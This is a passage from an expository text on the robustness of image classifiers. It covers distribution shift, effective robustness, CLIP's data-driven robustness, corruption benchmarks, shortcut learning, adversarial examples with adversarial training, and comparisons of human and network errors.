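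The press took ObjectNet as a sign that networks had learned to pass one test. Axios' *An obstacle course to make AI better* quoted Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, as saying that researchers had spent "tons of our resources overfitting on ImageNet". ObjectNet supports this if overfitting means learning how ImageNet's photographers framed things, but ImageNetV2 gives little evidence that networks had adapted to particular test images. However, networks with better ImageNet scores also did better on ObjectNet, so the effort spent on ImageNet was not wasted.

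### The line between ordinary and shifted accuracy

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely accuracy on familiar images predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones. They evaluated more than 3,000 models, from modern networks to decades-old statistical methods, and plotted each model's accuracy on images like its training images against its accuracy on shifted ones. For many pairs of test sets, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. They measured the fit by R², which is 1 if all points lie exactly on the line and 0 if the line explains none of the variation.

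| Training and ordinary test images | Shifted test images | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of its collection | 0.997 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |

Changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but rarely off it. This relationship is much more regular than the bounds for changed distributions imply, because one accuracy predicts the other even though the two are far apart.

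The points fit a straight line best after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Give each image a difficulty τ and each network a skill s, and suppose that the network gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the network's accuracy a on that set satisfies

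Φ⁻¹(a) = (s − μ) / √(1 + σ²)

The left-hand side is the transformed accuracy, which rises linearly with s on any test set. Plotting the networks' transformed accuracies on one test set against those on another therefore also gives a straight line. A harder test set has a higher μ, which lowers every network's accuracy but keeps their ranking the same.

Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration. Its main assumption is that an image that is hard for one network is hard for all of them, so we should expect exceptions where that is false. If networks with equal ordinary accuracy rely on different cues, and the shift removes only some of those cues, a single skill number no longer describes them.

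That plausibly explains the most serious exception Miller and colleagues found, which involved slides of lymph-node tissue that may contain breast cancer. Networks that were right on 95 percent of slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50 to 95 percent on slides from a new hospital, where stains and scanners differ. With only two possible answers, 50 percent is no better than guessing. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Accuracy also departs from the line for some computer-generated changes, such as certain kinds of random noise.

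*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that with noisy data and irrelevant features, models with higher ordinary accuracy can have lower accuracy on shifted images. It also proves a lower limit on the shifted error of linear classifiers under such conditions. Noise alone evidently isn't enough to cause this reversal, because ImageNet has many wrong labels and models that score higher on it still tend to score higher on ImageNetV2. Before choosing a model for a new use by its benchmark score, it is safer to test several models on a labelled sample of the new images and check whether those with higher benchmark scores are also more accurate on the sample.

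### Effective robustness

The line makes it possible to separate two reasons for a good result on new photographs. A network may simply be better at recognition in general, or it may lose less than other networks of its standard. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call the second quality effective robustness and define it as

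ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test, acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the line fitted to standard models.

For example, the formula for ImageNetV2 can serve as β. ResNet-152 scores 78.3 percent on ImageNet, so the line predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7 percent on the new photographs. ResNet-152 actually scores 67.0 percent, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points. A mid-sized version of CLIP scores 66.7 percent on ImageNet and 60.9 percent on ImageNetV2, where the line predicts 53.9 percent, so its effective robustness is 7.0 points. Despite its lower effective robustness, ResNet-152 is the better of the two for classifying the new photographs, because it names more of them correctly.

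A model can also gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. Suppose ResNet-152 ignored the image and guessed at random one time in five. Its accuracy would fall to 62.7 percent on ImageNet and 53.6 percent on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 49.4 percent on ImageNetV2, so the model's effective robustness would rise to 4.2 points. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in a model's accuracy on the shifted images after a modification. A useful technique has to raise both measures, but random guessing gives a relative robustness of −13.4 points.

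In 2020, hardly any technique made networks more robust to natural distribution shift. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used some method intended to make them robust. Methods that helped with artificially altered images mostly did not help with new photographs. Only larger and more varied training data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and unreliable. One network trained on 11,000 classes gained 2.1 points, and another trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. Of two networks trained on the same 300 million images at Google, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.2.

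### What made CLIP more robust

CLIP, the image-text model that OpenAI published in 2021, was an exception to this pattern. It learned from 400 million captioned images, not from ImageNet's labelled training set. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) that CLIP models lost about 6 points on ImageNetV2, where most ImageNet models lost 12. The CLIP models also lost less on ObjectNet, sketches and artistic renditions.

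CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so Fang and colleagues varied them one at a time. They first tested whether captions make a model more robust than class labels do. For 463,622 of ImageNet's training images, they recovered the original title, description and tags from Flickr. They trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with class labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, the two approaches gave about the same accuracy under distribution shift, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Starting training with CLIP's trained text component raised accuracy but did not change effective robustness.

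Fang and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, keeping varied images and removing nearly all the language. They took a collection of 15 million captioned Flickr photographs and trained a network on the images alone, by teaching it to recognise altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million photographs whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on the same collection with full captions scored 37.9 and 19.9 percent. The two had similar effective robustness, and both were above the line for ImageNet models.

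Three other candidates did no better than language:

- **The amount of data:** earlier experiments had shown that training on a random part of a collection lowers accuracy but keeps a model on the same line.
- **The wording of the class names:** across more than a hundred combinations of names and prompts, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, by about as much as mixing in random guesses would produce.
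- **The training objective:** CLIP learns by pulling matching pairs together and pushing others apart. Networks trained on ImageNet with similar objectives had little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training images is the main cause of CLIP's robustness, and that captions help indirectly by letting researchers use varied images without labelling them. The evidence is good for the models they trained, but these were far less accurate than OpenAI's, and the one trained on Flickr text reached only 31.5 percent on ImageNet. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) stresses that these results come from low-accuracy models, and still calls the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question. Language could have an effect in larger models that doesn't show up in small ones.

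Training on varied images might also help because some of them are nearly the same as the test images. A collection of 400 million web pictures, for example, contains many sketches, so a model trained on it may do well on a sketch test because it has seen near-copies of the test sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. LAION-400M contains near-copies of 3.1 percent of the pictures in the test set ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04 percent for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION was right on 35 percent of the test sketches that had no close match in its training data and on up to 69 percent of those with a copy.

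That comparison can't settle the question, because sketches that people copy around the web may also be the clearest. So for each test picture, the researchers found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar than that. This left a collection no closer to the test than ImageNet itself. CLIP models trained on such collections lost some accuracy on some tests but remained strong overall. Similar training images therefore help, but they explain only a minor part of CLIP's advantage.

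One weakness is that Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured similarity with another CLIP model. If a training picture resembles a test picture in a way that CLIP models use but this measure misses, the deletion would have left it in. They also found that they could discard three quarters of LAION without losing accuracy on six ImageNet-style tests, as long as they kept the 100 million images most similar to those tests. This suggests that much of a web collection contributes little to any particular test, and that the number of images is a poor description of the training data a model needs.

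### What counts as a shift for a model trained on the web

ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNetV2 are shifted relative to ImageNet, but not necessarily relative to the training data of a model trained on web images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that LAION, a dataset of web images, is more similar to ImageNet-Sketch than ImageNet's training set is, and less similar to ImageNet's validation images. ImageNet-Sketch is therefore a smaller shift for a model trained on LAION than for one trained on ImageNet, while ImageNet's validation images are a larger one.

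This changes how to interpret CLIP's effective robustness. Models trained on ImageNet have an advantage on ImageNet's own test because they have learned patterns specific to that dataset, and they lose this advantage on other tests. CLIP had less of this advantage to begin with, so it loses less. Its 7.0 points in the earlier example therefore partly measure how much ImageNet-trained models benefit from those patterns.

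Miller and colleagues had networks trained on ImageNet classify CIFAR-10 and its repeat, CIFAR-10.2, without training on either, so training gave them no advantage on the old test. Their accuracy still fell on the new test, but by less than that of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Some of the usual drop therefore comes from training on images like the old test's, and some from the new test being harder for networks generally. CLIP models did less well by this measure than the networks trained on ImageNet, although both lay above the usual line.

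The word "shift" is still useful if it always comes with a statement of what the model was trained on. Researchers can check this for LAION, which is public, but not for the private collection used to train OpenAI's CLIP. A partial substitute is to measure how similar each test picture is to the nearest training image, which treats unfamiliarity as a matter of degree. Another is to use new photographs, like those Barbu and colleagues commissioned, which no web collection could have contained at the time. They also put a one-pixel red border around every published image, which testers must remove, so that others could detect copies in later training sets. This only works for collections that people can search.

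Results on varied web images are a fair guide to how well a web-trained model will recognise a holiday snapshot, because the snapshot probably resembles many pictures in its training data. They may be a poorer guide for photographs from a new hospital scanner or a camera fixed to a tree, since even a very large web collection may contain few similar images.

### Fine-tuning and adaptation during use

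Developers often fine-tune a broadly trained model, meaning they train it further on labelled images for a particular job. This raises accuracy on that job's images but tends to reduce effective robustness. According to a summary by Fang and colleagues, Andreassen and colleagues found in 2021 that effective robustness falls almost steadily as fine-tuning proceeds. The home-advantage account predicts this, since a model trained further on ImageNet learns the dataset's peculiarities along with its classes.

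The loss is not always complete. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-trained networks on satellite images and on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. These networks fell on the same line as networks trained from scratch for the satellite images, but on a different line for the wildlife photographs. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints helps with photographs from cameras in new places, but helps little with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

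Whether robustness rises or falls during training can depend on the definition of robustness. Suppose a network improves from 60 to 70 percent on ImageNet and from 48 to 57 percent on new photographs. It now keeps 81 percent of its accuracy on the new photographs, up from 80 percent. But the ImageNetV2 line predicts a gain of 11.1 points on the new photographs, and the network gained only 9, so its effective robustness fell by 2.1 points. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, found this contradiction in small networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Networks that trained for longer kept a larger share of their accuracy under shift, but the trend reversed when he measured effective robustness as Taori and colleagues define it.

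Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to the pictures it receives while in use, without any labelled images. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 such methods on the same mid-sized CLIP model in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*

One method, TPT, makes many altered copies of a picture, such as crops, and keeps those on which the model is most confident. It then adjusts the text prompt to make the combined prediction more confident. TPS makes a similar adjustment to the stored representation of each class name. ZERO leaves the model unchanged and picks the class predicted most often across the confident copies. OnZeta and BCA learn from the sequence of pictures, for instance by estimating how common each class is. ImageNet-A in the table consists of photographs that an earlier network got wrong.

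| Method | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 66.7 | 60.9 | 47.9 | 46.1 |
| TPT | 68.9 | 63.1 | 52.1 | 47.9 |
| TPS | 70.3 | 64.0 | 58.4 | 50.3 |
| ZERO | 68.9 | 63.3 | 56.1 | 47.7 |
| OnZeta | 71.1 | 63.3 | 48.6 | 52.1 |
| BCA | 68.1 | 63.1 | 56.1 | 35.8 |

All five methods raise CLIP's accuracy on ImageNetV2 by 2 to 3 points, but most raise it at least about as much on ImageNet itself. By the formula above, CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is 7.0 points without adaptation and between 4.6 and 7.6 points with it. The methods mainly make CLIP somewhat more accurate in general, and do little to close the gap between its accuracy on old and new photographs.

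The larger gains on ImageNet-A probably come in large part from using several varied copies of each picture. ZERO gains 8 points there just by taking a vote across the copies, which fits the earlier finding that many failures come from poor framing. Huang and colleagues likewise found that using more copies and filtering them better mattered more than heavier adjustment. When they ran TPT for 20 steps per picture instead of one, its accuracy rose from 52.0 to 56.1 percent, but the test took about 15 times as long.

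No method was best on every kind of shift, and a method that raises accuracy on one kind can lower it on another. BCA gains 8 points on ImageNet-A but loses 10 on sketches. Without labels, a method has to rely on some other sign that an answer is right, usually the model's own confidence. A user with unlabelled pictures of a new kind can't tell from the adapted model's answers whether that sign is still reliable.

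## Experiments on deliberately altered images

New photographs differ from old ones in many ways at once, so it is hard to say what causes a drop in accuracy on them. An experimenter who alters an existing photograph can change one thing, such as the amount of blur, and keep the object, the setting and the label the same. If a network names the original correctly but misnames the blurred copy, the blur caused the error.

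Deliberately altered images are less realistic than photographs of the conditions they imitate. Real snow comes with flat light, covered roads and people in coats, while a computer effect may only add white flecks. Nobody knows how often each kind of damage occurs in the pictures people take, so average accuracy across many kinds does not estimate everyday accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that methods that improve accuracy on images damaged in this way seldom improve it on new photographs.

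### Fifteen kinds of damage at five strengths

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of this kind. It applies 15 types of damage, each at five strengths, to ImageNet's validation images. The types include the noise that appears in dim light, frosted-glass blur, motion blur, snow, fog, changes in brightness and JPEG compression. The test is meant for networks that have not been trained on these types of damage.

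Some types are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with AlexNet, the public version of the 2012 network. If E is the share of images that network f gets wrong with damage type c at strength s, its corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

The average over the 15 types, multiplied by 100, is the network's score. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

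ResNet-50 scored 76.7, meaning it made roughly a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged images. On undamaged images it made 45 percent fewer, with an error rate of 23.9 percent against AlexNet's 43.5 percent. Its lead was almost as large under changes in brightness, where it scored 57, but largely disappeared under frosted-glass blur, where it scored 89.

A network can improve its score just by being more accurate in general. Suppose that some type of damage leads AlexNet to misclassify 80 percent of images and ResNet-50 to misclassify 60 percent. ResNet-50's corruption error is then 75. But the damage added about the same amount to both networks' error, 36.5 points for AlexNet and 36.1 for ResNet-50. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculated a relative score, which counts only the added errors. This relative score hardly improved from AlexNet to the ResNets, and if anything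 got slightly worse.

Recent models do far better. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a network with seven billion weights, trained on images without labels or captions. The paper compares it with other networks after giving each a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 22.7 |
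| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 33.0 |

ImageNet-C scores normally give a model's error rate as a percentage of AlexNet's. If these scores do too, DINOv3's is about a quarter of ResNet-50's. On images damaged in a way that makes AlexNet misclassify 80 percent of them, a model with a score of 19.6 would misclassify about 16 percent.

Accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to how these models rank on damaged ones. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on ImageNet, but its error score on damaged images is about 50% higher. Networks that learn from images alone are often trained to match altered copies of the same picture, which may help explain why the DINO models do well on damaged images.

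Smaller networks perform much worse. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) reports scores of about 42.5 for two networks with 57 and 99 million weights. The most heavily altered images also remain difficult. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports 53.0 percent accuracy at the highest of the five strengths, using a method that keeps training a network while it is in use. Some of those images may have lost too much detail to be recognised. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering a network's internal representations, leaves out the highest strength because it alters the images too drastically.

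### Weather and style in graded steps

With image generators, researchers can make the changes look more natural while still controlling their strength. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion, which produces pictures from text, to make 192,168 images of 100 ImageNet classes. The images cover six kinds of weather or airborne dirt, such as snow, fog and sandstorms, and eight styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo.

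For each class and condition, the researchers trained a small set of extra weights for the generator. Multiplying these weights by a larger number makes the condition stronger, so the same scene can go from a dusting of snow to deep snow. The extra weights are off during the early steps of generation, which set the picture's layout, so the object keeps roughly the same form as the condition gets stronger.

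This makes it possible to find a network's failure point on a picture, the lowest strength at which it gives a wrong answer. Failures built up gradually as the snow got heavier, but with cartoon style most of them occurred around one strength. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that networks may start answering "comic book", another ImageNet class, at that strength. If so, some of these errors are reasonable descriptions of the picture.

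The ranking of networks sometimes changed with how strongly the images were altered, which a single average score would not show. An ordinary vision transformer (a type of network that compares patches of an image with one another) lost less accuracy than the other networks on mildly painted images, but more on strongly painted ones.

Training also mattered a great deal. Two transformers of the same size and nearly the same design had relative error scores of 0.93 and 0.61, on a scale where AlexNet scores 1. The one with the lower error was trained with a more modern procedure.

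In images generated at high strengths, the object can turn into something else, so Dünkel and colleagues used automatic checks to discard such pictures. On images that people had labelled, the checks removed 88 percent of the bad ones and 12 percent of the good ones. A later check by people found that about 1 percent of the remaining pictures showed the wrong thing.

The generated weather may also be too mild. A ResNet-50 trained on real photographs of ten kinds of object stayed at around 95 percent accuracy until the generated weather became fairly strong, and even then it scored higher than on real photographs of bad weather. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the difference to other faults in the real photographs, such as low image quality, and present evidence for this. But real weather also changes more of a scene than the generator does.

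### Does a larger model help?

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on a broader mix of alterations, including random colour changes, semi-transparent geometric masks, pasted objects, the types of damage used in ImageNet-C, and artistic renditions. For each model they measured the failure rate, meaning the share of images it classified correctly before the change but incorrectly afterwards.

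The failure rate was close to 50 percent for ResNet-50 and 10.3 percent for the largest DINOv2 model, the best of the 36. On a line fitted to all the models, the failure rate falls by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images, so going from ImageNet's 1.2 million images to 22 billion would reduce it only from about 36 to 23 percent. On a similar line for model size, it falls by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights.

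Larger models usually have more training data, so the effects of size and data overlap. When Zimmerli and colleagues estimated them together, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 12.5 points, and a tenfold increase in data with a gain of only 0.5. The models also differed in design and in how carefully their developers selected the images, so these figures describe a pattern among existing models and don't show what enlarging a particular one would do. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million selected images and did about as well as the largest SigLIP models, which were trained on roughly 155 times as many.

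Training on altered images improved accuracy, but only on similar alterations. Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet-50 further on pictures with coloured masks over them. It then recognised pictures more accurately when the masks had other shapes, sizes and angles, but not when they had colours that weren't in the training images.

### Shortcuts and backgrounds

Neural networks learn shortcuts because training rewards the use of any cue that predicts the label, whether or not that cue helps define the object.

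Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of wolves and huskies, with 95 percent of the wolves standing on snow and 95 percent of the huskies on grass. The animals look alike, so judging by shape alone is right 90 percent of the time. A network that relied only on shape and one that relied only on the background would score as follows.

| Cue | Ordinary held-out test (%) | Ground chosen at random (%) | Ground swapped (%) |
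|---|---|---|---|
| Snow or grass | 95 | 50 | 5 |
| Shape of the animal | 90 | 90 | 90 |

A network that uses only the background scores higher on the ordinary test than one that uses only the animal's shape. If the two cues err independently, a network that used both would still follow the background whenever they conflicted. For a wolf-shaped animal on grass, the grass favours "husky" by 19 to 1 and the shape favours "wolf" by 9 to 1, so the combined odds are 19 to 9 for "husky". More photographs from the same source wouldn't change this, because they would have the same mix of snow and grass.

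The often-told story of a military network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks is probably a legend, according to Gwern Branwen's investigation, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Branwen adds that a well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow did exist, but that its makers trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice.

Experiments that remove an object's surroundings provide better evidence that networks use the background. Cropping images to the object lowered EVA-02's accuracy in Volkov and colleagues' test on ImageNet, but raised accuracy in Borji's test on ObjectNet.

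The opposite results make sense if networks use the background to help recognise objects. ImageNet's objects mostly appear where one would expect them, so the background helps. ObjectNet's photographers put objects in randomly chosen rooms, so the background is often misleading. However, cropping changes more than the background, so these results are only suggestive.

The background of a picture can help a network recognise an object. A small grey blur beside a keyboard is probably a computer mouse, and a network that ignored the keyboard would do worse on most pictures of desks. Relying on the background becomes a problem when an object no longer appears with its usual setting. For instance, a medical network that has learned to recognise a hospital's scanner along with the disease can fail on scans from other hospitals. Surface texture can mislead a network in a similar way when it doesn't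 match an object's shape.

### How tiny changes add up

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. It works because it alters many pixels at once, each in the direction that most increases the network's error.

That direction comes from the gradient, which measures how much the network's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Training uses a closely related calculation to adjust the network's weights to fit an image. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes gradients as a double-edged sword because the same calculus can be used to adjust an image so that the network misclassifies it.

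A very simple classifier is enough to see the effect. Suppose that it multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

d = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

It answers "wolf" if d is positive and "husky" if d is negative. If every pixel value may change by at most ε, the largest possible change in d is

ε × Σᵢ |wᵢ|

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose each value runs from 0 to 1 and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing a value by 1/255 moves it one step on the usual brightness scale, which is too small a change for anyone to see. If every value moves one step in the direction that lowers d, then d falls by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. An image with d = 3, which the softmax turns into 95 percent confidence in "wolf", then has d = −2.9 and gets 95 percent confidence in "husky".

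If each value were instead raised or lowered at random by the same amount, most of the effects would cancel out, and d would typically change by only about 0.015. The aligned change is nearly 400 times as large, a factor equal to the square root of the number of values. The potential for this kind of error therefore grows with the size of the image.

A deep network responds to very small changes in an image roughly as a weighted sum would, with the gradient in place of the weights. This explains how a tiny change can have a large effect, but not why trained networks are so sensitive to patterns that people don't notice.

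### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly even after the most harmful change within a set limit. For N images with labels yᵢ, a network f and a limit ε on the change δ to any pixel value, it is

(1/N) × Σᵢ min over |δ| ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

The expression in square brackets equals 1 if the network's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A single change that causes a wrong answer makes the minimum 0, so the network gets no credit for that image.

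RobustBench, a public ranking of networks built to resist deliberate changes to images, tests them with a fixed set of automated attacks called AutoAttack. These attacks cannot try every possible change, so a network that classifies an image correctly under all of them may still misclassify it after some other change. The published figures are therefore upper limits. For example, RobustBench lists one network with a robust accuracy of 44.78 percent under AutoAttack, but a further attack lowered it to 42.25 percent.

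Without a defence, robust accuracy can be close to zero. In *AGC* (2026), a version of CLIP tested on eight image collections had an average accuracy of 53.2 percent on the original images and 0.4 percent under attack.

The main defence is adversarial training. At each step, the training procedure looks for a harmful change to each image and adjusts the weights to classify the changed image correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 networks from RobustBench, nearly all of them trained in this way, with ordinary networks. The table combines its figures with RobustBench's for CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. The limit is 8/255 for both CIFAR collections and 4/255 for ImageNet.

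| Collection | Leading robust network, unaltered images (%) | Same network, robust accuracy (%) | Best ordinary network, unaltered images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.2 | 42.7 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet | 78.8 | 62.1 | 91.0 |

On ImageNet, the defended network is 12 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary network, and an attacker can still make it fail on 38 percent of images. Even on CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks make almost no errors on unaltered images, an attacker can make the defended network fail on a quarter of images.

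Some of the 12 points come from differences in design between the networks compared. When Bunzel compared each of the 30 ImageNet networks with an ordinary network of the same or a closely related design, the average loss was 8.5 points. The true loss may be larger, because some of the ordinary networks were trained with an older procedure than the best now available.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report similar figures in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, for four defended networks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The weakest network scored 71.0 percent on the original images and 42.2 percent under attack, while the strongest scored 79.7 and 62.3 percent. The newest RobustBench entries in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024, so newer networks may perform better than those ranked.

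### Real patterns or imprecise boundaries

An image altered to mislead one network often misleads others as well, and often into giving the same wrong answer. This suggests that adversarial examples are not just accidents of a particular network's training, since separate accidents wouldn't usually lead different networks to the same mistake.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an explanation that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class, though people don't see them and a small change can reverse them. They called these patterns non-robust features. Training rewards a network for predicting the label, whether it uses an outline or a faint pattern to do so. Networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar patterns and so share the same weaknesses.

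The researchers' main evidence was an experiment with deliberately mismatched labels. In a simplified version, they alter photographs of birds until a network classifies them as bicycles, and label them "bicycle". They do the reverse with photographs of bicycles. To a person, every label in the new collection is wrong. The researchers then train a new network on this collection alone and test it on ordinary photographs.

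The new network did well on the ordinary photographs. It could not have learned to do this from the visible objects, because they had the wrong labels, so it must have learned from the faint patterns. Those patterns must therefore also occur in real photographs of the class.

The account would also explain why defended networks are less accurate on ordinary images, since they have to give up patterns that carry real information. It also fits a result from Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who trained a network on handwritten digits to resist small changes. The changes that eventually fooled it made sense to a person, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7.

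A rival explanation is that an exact boundary between classes is difficult to draw when each image consists of thousands of numbers. Justin Gilmer and colleagues tested this with artificial data that contained no faint patterns. Each point lay on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network had to classify each point by its sphere. After training on a million points, it made no errors on ten million new ones.

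The network's boundary should have passed between the two spheres in every direction, but in most of the directions that defined its shape, it lay inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one. The network gave the wrong answer for points in those places. Such points were so rare that ten million random tests found none, but a deliberate search could find them.

The two accounts are compatible. The experiment with mismatched labels shows that some adversarial examples use patterns that really predict the class, but not that all do. The spheres experiment shows that such errors can arise without any faint patterns, though in a problem much simpler than recognising a wolf. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* concludes that both probably contribute.

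Removing non-robust features may not be enough to make a network classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of defended networks confidently disagreed, and asked people to choose between the two answers. Another 17 defended networks, not used to make the images, agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. The researchers chose contentious images, so the gap is likely to be smaller on ordinary photographs.

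### Accidents and attacks

Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish average performance over common kinds of damage from performance under the worst change anyone could choose for a particular network. The two can differ greatly. The version of CLIP whose accuracy fell to 0.4 percent under attack would still get about 53 percent of the unaltered images right, and random camera noise would almost never align with its gradient.

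The results on blur, fog and compression matter more to someone who just wants to know what is in a photograph. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of common edit, such as JPEG compression and changes in brightness. They found that the models were generally not robust to these edits, which changed the list of numbers a model uses to represent an image and made classifiers built on those numbers less accurate. Further training reduced the problem without making the models less useful.

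Multimodal language models have similar trouble. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tested 23 models with publicly available weights on questions about damaged videos. Errors in the video data lowered their average accuracy from 80.7 to 76.4 percent. Obstruction by glass was the most harmful kind of damage for all 23 models, and poor focus was the second most harmful for all but one.

Shortcuts can also cause errors for ordinary users when nobody is trying to fool the network, for example when a wolf is standing on grass. The network's confidence can be as high as it was on the test, so the user may get no warning.

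Robust accuracy matters when someone gains from an error, such as a person trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter. Keeping the network secret protects it only partly, because images that mislead one network often mislead another. If nobody has such a motive, the defended networks in Bunzel's comparison would usually be the worse choice, because they make more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

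Adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a neural network misclassify them, count against the claim that networks can recognise what is in any image. That claim covers altered images too, and people can often recognise these without noticing any change.

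## People and networks tested on the same images

People correctly recognise many of the altered images that mislead networks, so the two must recognise objects in partly different ways. Accuracy alone would not reveal this difference. A person and a network can each name 80 of 100 pictures correctly, with the person failing predictably on the 20 blurriest and the network failing unexpectedly on 20 sharp pictures of objects seen from odd angles.

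### Measuring whether mistakes coincide

In 2020 Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed a measure called error consistency. It shows how far two observers fail on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two accuracies. If the observers' errors were unrelated, they would both be right on a share p₁p₂ of the images and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The agreement to expect by chance is therefore

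c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If c_obs is the share of images on which they really are both right or both wrong, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For two observers who each get 80 of 100 images right, c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The result then depends on how many of their 20 errors fall on the same images:

| Images that both get wrong | c_obs | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
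| 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |

Without the correction for chance, any two accurate observers would look alike. Two observers who are each right 95 percent of the time agree on 90.5 percent of images even if their errors are unrelated (Athreya and Malladi, *More Accurate, Less Human*, 2026).

κ between two people is also below 1. In the silhouette test that Athreya and Malladi use, it averages 0.489 over all pairs of people and ranges from 0.150 to 0.812. A network that scores about 0.49 against people therefore matches a person's errors about as closely as another person does on average.

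The measure does not distinguish between different wrong answers. If a person calls a dog a cat and a network calls it a truck, they count as agreeing, because both are wrong. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore also counts how often two observers give the same wrong answer. Both measures need images hard enough to produce errors, so clear photographs are of little use.

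### Conditions for a fair comparison

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that a difference in scores may come from the demands of the test rather than from ability. The people who lost points on ImageNet for not knowing terrier breeds could still see the dogs. He recommended testing people and networks under the same limits as far as possible, including the same time and the same choice of answers.

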